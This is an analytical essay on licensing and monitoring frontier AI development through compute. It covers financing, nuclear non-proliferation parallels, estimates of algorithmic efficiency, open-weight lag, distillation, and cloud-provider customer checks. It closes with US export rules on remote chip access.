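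Companies own most of the computing power used for AI. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, industry's share rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The money comes from customers, shareholders and lenders. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one private funding round, and its revenue had passed $40 billion a year by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Epoch AI expected the largest cloud companies' capital spending to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, and they would then have to borrow or draw on savings. Even so, Epoch AI concluded from its study of Anthropic's plans that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

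Frontier AI now takes more capital than the first atomic bomb did, and private firms are raising it. This weakens one common argument for licensing, because high cost still limits the number of developers but no longer puts the government in charge of them, as it did in 1942. A licence would have to restrain companies that can fund their own work and have promised investors a return.

At $8.5 billion a year, a one-gigawatt site costs its owner about $23 million a day, so delay is expensive. A company waiting 45 days for permission to train would bear about $1 billion in costs, though it could recover much of this by using the chips for inference or smaller experiments. A regulator should expect companies to lobby hard over deadlines, since they will be able to calculate the cost of each week's delay.

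Private finance also helps a regulator, because investors demand information. The best figures on MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the companies had to publish before selling shares, and Denain and Wu hope for more when the large American developers do the same. Even without legal powers, the research group Epoch AI now tracks 86 data centre sites that hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It finds smaller sites harder to spot, so a government that wanted to track the rest would need reports from owners and chip sellers.

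### Why cheap enrichment did not produce many nuclear states

High costs help a regulator find developers. If costs fall far enough, as critics of licensing expect, that advantage disappears. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent because they stayed rare long after many countries could afford them. Whether the precedent applies to AI depends on why nuclear weapons stayed rare.

Kemp, a former adviser on non-proliferation at the US State Department, thinks restrictions on technology deserve little of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with resources that many developing countries could now match. He concludes that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

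Most countries that could build a bomb chose not to. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but did not go on to build a weapon. In an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*, Kemp argues that a state facing no serious threat has more to gain from trade and good relations with the United States than from a weapon. Most governments have also signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many believe that responsible countries don't have nuclear weapons. Kemp would therefore address the fears and the desire for status that make governments want them. He would keep some export controls, because they still limit the spread of more advanced centrifuges and other routes to a weapon. They can also add to the difficulties of badly run programmes such as Libya's.

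In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery (2025) gives more weight to what happens after a country acquires the technology. States transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, usually with disappointing results. Blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. The recipient also needs engineers, suppliers, competent managers and a strong reason to continue. Montgomery thinks the lack of such a reason kept Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploring the idea, though he admits that motives are hard to study.

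Montgomery's main case is A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from a European company for Pakistan and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong. Citing Kemp, Montgomery says Pakistan needed six years to get a working design from them, while countries that developed their own simpler machines took two on average. Khan's customers all used the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. In 2003 American and British agencies tracked a shipment for Libya from the factory to the ship, which the authorities then intercepted.

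The spread of centrifuges shows that controls, surveillance and the difficulty of the work reinforce one another. A buyer who cannot make a part at home has to order it abroad, where someone may notice. Montgomery goes too far, however, in concluding that the spread was a success for non-proliferation. Pakistan got its bomb, and he accepts that Khan's designs have helped North Korea to enlarge its arsenal.

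The supply of fissile material also still affects how fast a determined state can build nuclear weapons. *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (Laderman, Gough and colleagues, 2026) compares North Korea with nine other countries that have or had nuclear weapons, and finds that the amount of fissile material available did much to determine the size and pace of a programme. A shortage still limits North Korea. China built up a large stock early, and after that the number of weapons it made depended on its strategy.

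South Africa's history fits both explanations. Sanctions forced it to solve some engineering problems alone and buy equipment through secret networks, but did not stop it, partly because nuclear export controls did not cover most of what it bought. It gave up its weapons as the Cold War was ending, after Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola. By then the arsenal had become an obstacle to rejoining the international community. Supply controls cannot explain that decision. These cases suggest that motives explain why most capable states stopped, while controls mainly slowed the ones that carried on. Nobody knows how many more would have tried without the controls and the treaty.

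Motives make voluntary restraint less likely for frontier AI than for nuclear weapons. A country at peace gives up little by going without a bomb, which it could not sell or use in ordinary life. A company that gave up frontier AI would lose a business worth tens of billions of dollars a year, and a government might fear falling behind economically and militarily. Developers are more likely to refrain voluntarily from specific acts that most of them don't want to commit, such as releasing a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen. A licence could restrain the developers who would otherwise commit those acts, but it would work against commercial motives if it tried to keep most companies out of the field.

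The difficulty of developing frontier AI gives some protection against its spread, but only at the training stage. A new developer has to learn a great deal that published papers leave out, which is one reason OpenAI spends so much on experiments. The finished weights contain the results of that learning, so anyone who copies them can skip the years of engineering that Khan's customers still had to do after they received the plans.

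## How fast a given AI capability becomes cheaper

Copying someone else's weights is the cheapest way to get a capable model, but training an equally capable one from scratch gets cheaper every year. The best models, meanwhile, keep getting more expensive. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's computing bill at fourfold. The rising cost of the best models keeps the number of potential licence holders small, but other developers can reach the same abilities later for less money, perhaps without a licence.

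### Wider access and better performance

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could correctly classify 93 per cent of the images in a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to two causes: chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. They combine the two in one formula:

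p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

An investment of i dollars buys fₕ(i) operations, and the algorithm fₐ turns those operations into performance p. When either function improves, a developer can reach the old performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, or get better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

If a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, the biggest spender reaches that level first. Further improvements make such a model affordable for a medium-sized company and eventually for an individual. By then the biggest spender has used the same improvements to move ahead again. A government that supervises only the biggest spenders would therefore learn of most dangerous abilities early, but it could not stop them from spreading. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous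 ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period".

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so extra spending improved accuracy very little and everyone else caught up. However, leaders also raise their spending faster than anyone else and keep their best methods secret, which puts them further ahead than the formula implies. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's.

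*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a similar pattern among 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models, but technique mattered much more for weaker ones. The least compute that any major developer used to achieve a modest score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold in about two years. A small firm with good ideas is therefore unlikely to overtake the leading developers, but it may match the performance of their earlier models.

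### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually infer it by comparing models from different years and working out how much less compute the later ones needed to reach the same score.

The best-known historical estimate comes from a 2024 study by a team led by Anson Ho, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The team fitted a formula in which models predict text with fewer errors as their size and training data grow, and in which later models use both more efficiently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports the team's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell about 2.7-fold a year, with a corresponding range of 1.8-fold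 to 6.3-fold.

How well a model predicts text is only a rough guide to what it can do, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. To estimate how much ability increases with compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe but differ in compute. They attributed any further gain over time to better algorithms.

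Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, halving about every 4.6 months. But the estimate depends heavily on the model family used. It is about fourfold a year with Llama 2 and about twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and they could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development, gives much higher numbers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI fitted a trend only to models that reached some level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. On that trend, the compute needed for a given level of ability fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025.

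*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller gains from experiments that trained small models with and without particular innovations. Together, the innovations tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of 10, while the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. The researchers could account for most of the difference only by assuming that some innovations help large models more than small ones. The main one was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they set higher performance targets.

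Extrapolating to the large models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data another 3.7-fold. Everything else contributed very little:

3,360 ÷ (352 × 3.7) ≈ 2.6

If they are right, small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than the headline rates suggest, which would help a regulator. They tested only small models, though, so the larger figures are projections. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, accepts that progress has favoured large runs but adds that a lasting limit on compute might lead researchers to look for methods that suit small ones. A strict threshold could therefore encourage such methods and become obsolete sooner.

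Tadepalli pooled four estimates, giving half the weight to a study of falling prices for using open-weight models. He arrived at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, and notes that his sources disagree by a factor of ten. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a figure of 3.5-fold from the length of the software tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates only 1.6-fold if the size of the model and its training data stay the same.

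MIRI's and Gundlach's estimates differ partly because MIRI's method counts more of the things that help a follower catch up, which include better data, extra training after the main run and learning from stronger models. Everything that helps followers matters to a regulator, so 1.6-fold is probably too low for this purpose. But a rate measured on the most economical models may not apply to abilities that frontier models have just acquired.

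### From $100 million to $6 million in two years

A simple example shows how the two causes combine. A company spends $100 million on a training run. At $2 an hour for each chip, the money buys 50 million chip-hours. With the chips in the earlier examples, that is 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Suppose that the compute needed for the same ability halves every 8 months and the price of compute halves every 24. Two years later:

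Compute: 24 ÷ 8 = 3 halvings, so 7.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 8 = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Price: 24 ÷ 24 = 1 halving

Cost: $100 million ÷ (8 × 2) = $6.25 million

Reaching the same ability now takes a sixteenth as many operations, so the training run has fallen below the threshold. Cheaper chips did not cause this, because the threshold is measured in operations rather than dollars. They only let more people afford the run.

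The newer estimates change the answer a lot. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year. Every table row after the example uses that rate for prices.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute | Cost after two years | Compute after two years (FLOP) | Time to fall below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2.8-fold | $6.25 million | 9 × 10²⁴ | 23 months |
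| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | $17 million | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 50 months |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | $7.1 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 26 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | $1.2 million | 2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | $170,000 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | $12,000 | 2 × 10²² | 6 months |

The last row is hard to believe as the amount of compute needed for independent development, because the best small models often learn from larger ones, whose compute the total leaves out. Even without MIRI's figures, the threshold might keep covering this ability for four years or for barely one, so a legislature that writes a number into a statute has to guess how long it will work.

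The regulator could lower the threshold to keep up. In the example, it would have to cut the threshold from 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁵ within two years. That is close to the level that Kumar and Manning expect more than a hundred models to have passed by the end of 2028. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors likewise must either monitor a growing number of computers or monitor a very large number from the start.

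### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek became the standard example of cheap AI after it released its V3 model in December 2024. Its technical report put the training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which at an assumed $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or fragment of a word, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Mertens and colleagues use the common rule of six operations per parameter per token:

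6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵, so the threshold would have missed V3, even though the model was close to the frontier of its day. V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier. On a combined measure in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered the final training run of V3. The company's report said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and priced the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them. Denain and Wu found that final runs took between about 10 and 23 per cent of research computing at three other companies. If DeepSeek was similar, its research computing cost roughly $24 million to $56 million. That is still cheap compared with what leading AI developers spend, but the work also takes an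 experienced team and a large stock of chips, so a newcomer with $5.6 million could not have made V3.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 further trained to reason at length before answering. The company later put the cost of that extra training at $294,000. Adding a major new ability to a strong existing base model can therefore cost very little.

### Learning from a stronger model

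Distillation explains some of the other cheap successes. A developer collects a strong model's answers to a large number of questions, preferably with the reasoning written out, and trains its own smaller model to produce similar answers. The strong model's answers are mostly correct and to the point, so the smaller model learns more from them than from the same amount of ordinary web text, which is full of errors and irrelevant material.

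A compute threshold can miss a model trained to imitate a stronger one, because someone else has already used most of the compute. The stronger model might have taken 10²⁶ operations to train and its imitator 10²⁴, but only the 10²⁴ counts towards the imitator's total. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress for much the same reason.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model. A company that keeps its weights private can limit each customer's queries, hide the model's reasoning and close suspicious accounts, and a licence could require these measures. Anthropic's complaint that MiniMax had extracted 13 million exchanges suggests that they don't always work. But nobody can distil a model before its developer lets anyone use it, so delaying release also delays imitators, though not developers who work independently.

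### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Most people who want a capable model will download one rather than train or distil it. The lag that matters most for them is the time between a frontier model's release and the publication of weights that match it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that lag in days. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from the release of the first proprietary model to score at least as high on the Progress Index to the publication of the open model's weights. The index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, allows comparisons over time. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model at the end of 2026, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

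By 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Kimi scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Other measures put Kimi either closer to the frontier or further from it. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Kimi scored 55 at its launch in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both on 53, and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

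Agent Arena ranks models by what happens in real users' sessions, including praise, complaints and failed commands. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese site IT Home.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. In late 2026, the lag is probably three or four months on most published scores, and possibly longer in practical use.

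Open-weight models still lag behind the best closed models because of the performance effect. The newsletter Interconnects describes open-weight models as being in "perpetual catch-up", since the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

Downloading Kimi is easier than running it. The weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, as 问舟 points out, which is too much for a home computer. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed version needs at least 18 of them. At $2 an hour each, renting them would cost $36 an hour, which a criminal group or a small company could easily afford.

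### More thinking and scattered training

As o1 showed, a threshold on training compute misses the ability that a model gains by working on a problem for longer. A user can also run any model many times and keep the best result. Suppose that a model writes a working attack program in 5 per cent of its attempts, and that a computer can test each one. With 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is:

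1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

Real attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the gain is usually smaller. It is also much smaller when the answer is hard to check, as with a pathogen design.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that governments may have to monitor inference if longer thinking makes models dangerous. He adds that if longer thinking takes a great deal of compute, it may only be possible at large sites that inspectors already watch. Watching those sites would help against someone who wants to run a million copies of a model, but not against someone who wants 50 attempts at one task.

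Training spread across many sites creates a different problem. Normally, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, which takes very fast connections within one site. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary of its results, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. A threshold on total operations would still apply to such a run, and the company would have to report it, but a dishonest developer could try to hide it by using many sites, each too small for anyone to inspect.

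The evidence so far is reassuring about the frontier but less so about older abilities. Alexander puts the largest successful scattered run at 0.1 per cent of the frontier. If the frontier is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, that is 5 × 10²³, or a twentieth of the European threshold. But if the compute needed to match DeepSeek's V3 has halved every 8 months since December 2024, it has fallen from 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²³, which a scattered run could now supply. This assumes that the gains apply in full to small runs, which Gundlach's experiments give reason to doubt.

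Barnett lists some possible countermeasures. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lower the cluster size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could look for traffic from scattered training, though a skilled developer might disguise it, and intelligence agencies could search for the developers. Barnett thinks governments would also need to restrict some AI research to hold back AI for more than a few months. If that research continued, a single consumer chip might one day be enough to train a dangerous model, and he thinks control through compute would then probably be infeasible.

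### How much time a frontier licence buys

How much time a frontier licence gives society to prepare depends on how a dangerous ability spreads.

One route is for a poorer developer to train its own model. If the largest run costs $700 million, the cost of matching it has to fall 70-fold before a developer with $10 million can afford to do so. At the rates in the worked example, the cost falls fourfold a year, so this takes about three years. With the sixfold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimate and the faster fall in prices, it takes just under two years. Even at MIRI's highest rate, it takes about eleven months.

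The other route is for a well-funded follower to publish its weights, which at present takes three or four months. For now, the time available therefore depends on when a handful of companies with large budgets decide to publish, rather than on cheaper training. A government can identify those companies, but no single government has authority over all of them. The United States could stop Amazon from publishing Ergo, but it would gain very little while people can download a better Chinese model. If China and the United States both restricted publication, the delay could grow from a few months to a year or more.

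A licence can also help officials start preparing earlier. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not notice a dangerous ability straight away, and that some abilities may be discovered only after release. If a licence required tests during development and a confidential report of the results, officials could begin work while the model was still private. Two months of private testing plus a 93-day lag would give them about five months.

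Five months could make a real difference to the security of widely used software if licensed developers used their best models to find flaws for others to fix. Web browsers and phones mostly update themselves, but defenders still have to be quick. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000, before users had received the updates. The fixes were already public, so anyone could work out what they repaired. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can leave attackers less time by sending out updates sooner. Owners of hospital equipment and factory controls often leave old software running for years, so five months would change little for them.

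Companies that publish weights can add some protection of their own. Moonshot measured Kimi's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights, as Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The Next Web reported in October that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor. Most of the increase in hacking ability therefore remained. The reduction was voluntary, and Moonshot decided how large it would be.

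A few months are probably too short to prepare defences against biological attacks. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months to get from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, with enormous public spending and no attacker trying to defeat them. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model. Companies that make synthetic DNA could use the time to add new sequences to their screening lists if they already screen orders, but if a legislature still has to make screening compulsory, a five-month delay may end before the bill passes. Two or three years would be enough to build laboratories, stockpile protective equipment and introduce screening, but a frontier licence could provide that much time only if nobody published comparable weights.

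Delay helps least against a model that its own developer cannot control. Defenders could not safely use such a model, and Pilz and colleagues point out that the ability to build one would keep spreading even if the leading companies recognised the danger and refused to deploy it. The delay would help only if researchers used it to learn how to control such models, and nobody knows how long that would take.

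## Renting computing power from cloud providers

A developer that wants to match an older frontier model for a few million dollars can rent chips from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and sells the use of its computers. Renting lets more developers train capable models. It also makes them depend on a supplier, which a government can order to check its customers and turn some away.

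### How a rental works

Anyone with a credit card can rent a few chips by the hour. Thousands of chips that can work together on one job are much scarcer, so a developer who needs them usually signs a contract that reserves them for months or years. The developer copies its training data to the provider's storage, runs its own training program on the rented chips and saves the model's weights during training. When training ends, it can download the weights and leave, or keep renting chips to run the model for its own customers.

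Nvidia's top chip, the B300, rented for $7.19 an hour on 24 November 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*. The figure comes from Liquid Compute, a start-up that is building an exchange for computing capacity. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Suppose that a B300 can perform 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of its predecessor, the B200, and achieves 40 per cent of that:

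3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.3 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 1 million chip-hours

The run would cost about $7.2 million, and 700 chips would finish it in two months. A year earlier, when a B300 cost $4.55 an hour, the same run would have cost $4.5 million. A dollar spent on renting this chip now buys less compute than it did then, whereas people who forecast that training will get cheaper usually assume that a dollar buys more every year.

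The largest cloud providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put their shares of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at 29, 20 and 13 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Those figures include ordinary business computing, so they are only a rough guide to who rents out AI chips. Many smaller firms, known as neoclouds, specialise in renting out these chips, and Liquid Compute tracks more than 200 data centre companies.

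Some of the leading AI developers are among the biggest customers of cloud providers. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a week later it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic, already a large Amazon customer, announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips, and in November it committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Regulators already know about these two companies, so customer checks would be more useful for finding developers they don't know about.

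### What a provider can see

Cloud providers already keep the records they need for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists these as the type of chips, the hours used, how the chips are connected, the power they draw and the network traffic. A provider can use the chip type and the hours to work out the largest training run a customer could have completed.

The bill does not show what the customer trained, what data they used or how capable the model is. A provider could try to inspect the work on its machines, but customers pay for privacy, and encryption can hide some of that work from the provider.

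Ansari describes programs that use power draw, network traffic and similar signals to tell AI training from other work, with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, many alarms can be false if training is rare. Suppose that 500 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are AI training and that the program is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It correctly flags 475 training jobs but also flags 475 of the other 9,500, so half of its alarms are false. The provider could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only its largest customers. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested the programs on customers who disguise their work. Recognising a training job also does not show whether the model will be dangerous.

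### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that companies that rent out computing power should have to establish who their customers are, as banks do. The government would set a compute threshold and adjust it as technology changes. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Officials would acquire the skills to run the scheme with the industry, and would persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

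*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) adds that providers can protect models from theft, verify what customers tell them and enforce a regulator's decisions. Suppose a customer asks for the 20,000 chips in the earlier examples and the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. The provider first checks the customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. It then counts chip-hours. At 40 per cent efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, and a warning set at half that number would go off after 72 days. The provider doesn't know the customer's real efficiency. If it cautiously assumed 100 per cent, it would count 10²⁶ operations after 58 days. Either way, it could alert the regulator without reading any of the customer's data or code. If the customer had no licence, the regulator could order the provider to cut off the customer's access that day.

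This arrangement works best for models that are expensive to train. To catch a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3, the government would have to set the threshold at about 700 B300 chips rented for two months. Drug companies and weather forecasters might rent that much too, and Egan and Heim want to spare customers who are not developing frontier AI.

Providers also have conflicting interests. They lose money whenever they refuse a customer, so a government would have to penalise those that ignore violations. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop their own models, and a duty to question customers would give them a reason to ask competitors about their plans. Someone other than the cloud division would have to check these companies' own runs.

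Cloud companies may have some control over finished models too, including open-weight ones. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes talks in which Moonshot sought up to 30 per cent of the revenue from its Kimi K3 model on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. Analysts think most companies would struggle to run the 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves. A government could therefore deprive many ordinary businesses of it by ordering the clouds to drop it, but a criminal group could still run a downloaded copy.

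Customer checks cannot cover a developer that owns its chips, and they cover foreign providers only if another government cooperates or the provider depends on American suppliers. A customer that divides its work among several providers may look small to each of them. Ansari considers identity checks simple for a single provider but difficult to coordinate across many. A regulator would have to combine the providers' reports, giving the government a detailed record of who uses large computers.

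### Buying enrichment without building a plant

Most countries with nuclear power stations have no enrichment plant. A utility buys uranium and pays one of a few companies, such as Urenco in Europe or Rosatom in Russia, to enrich it. Supporters of supply guarantees argue that a country sure of its fuel has less reason to build a plant that could also make material for bombs. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States and buys the fuel for its reactors abroad. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor-grade uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails.

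Iran shows what can happen when a customer stops trusting its supplier. In the 1970s it invested in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but it received none of the company's enriched uranium after the 1979 revolution. Iranian governments have since cited this as a reason to enrich at home.

Cloud computing fits the comparison in this respect. A Chinese developer that can count on renting Nvidia's chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. Restricting rentals gives the developer a reason to switch, much as bans on chip sales do.

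The comparison between cloud providers and uranium enrichment companies fails because their customers receive different things. An enrichment company decides how far to enrich the uranium, usually to less than 5 per cent for a power station. Weapons need about 90 per cent, so the customer cannot make a bomb from the fuel without its own enrichment plant. A cloud customer chooses what to train and leaves with the finished weights, so it is more like someone who rents the centrifuges and runs them unsupervised. Reactors also use up their fuel, so the supplier can reconsider whether to provide more, whereas model weights don't wear out.

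A customer who pays for answers from a model on another company's servers is in a position much closer to a nuclear utility's, because the customer depends on continued supply and never holds the weights. A supply guarantee based on those for nuclear fuel should therefore promise access to finished models rather than to rented chips. Such a guarantee would be less useful to a developer that wants to build its own models, and a government might reject it for fear of depending on a foreign company.

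### American law before November 2026

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a January 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. BIS concluded that export rules did not apply to cloud computing capacity, and confirmed this in 2014.

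President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the cloud providers instead. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules to carry it out. They would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses, and to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with the potential to help hackers. The department had not finalised the rules when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The requirement to identify customers also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation removed only part of its legal basis.

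The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Customer identification returned in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider chip sales to China case by case and required recipients to identify their own customers and block unauthorised remote access. In the same month the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, which Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes as a move to close the rental loophole. The House vote alone did not change the law, and Wiley notes that American export controls still allowed these rentals until November.

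### The rule on overseas data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026 with a regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Officials decide each application on its merits.

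Sellers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. If a data centre takes on customers covered by the rules after it has received the chips, its owner or operator must apply for a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions.

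The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. Systems that generate text, images, video or code are not exempt, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*.

A separate provision requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. BIS may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion.

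"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit applies to one data centre, or to several that share work as a single system. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, or 330 B200s.

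At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. With the usual 40 per cent efficiency, a customer using exactly that much would need the following times:

| Training run | Operations | Time at the rule's limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| A run at the European threshold | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
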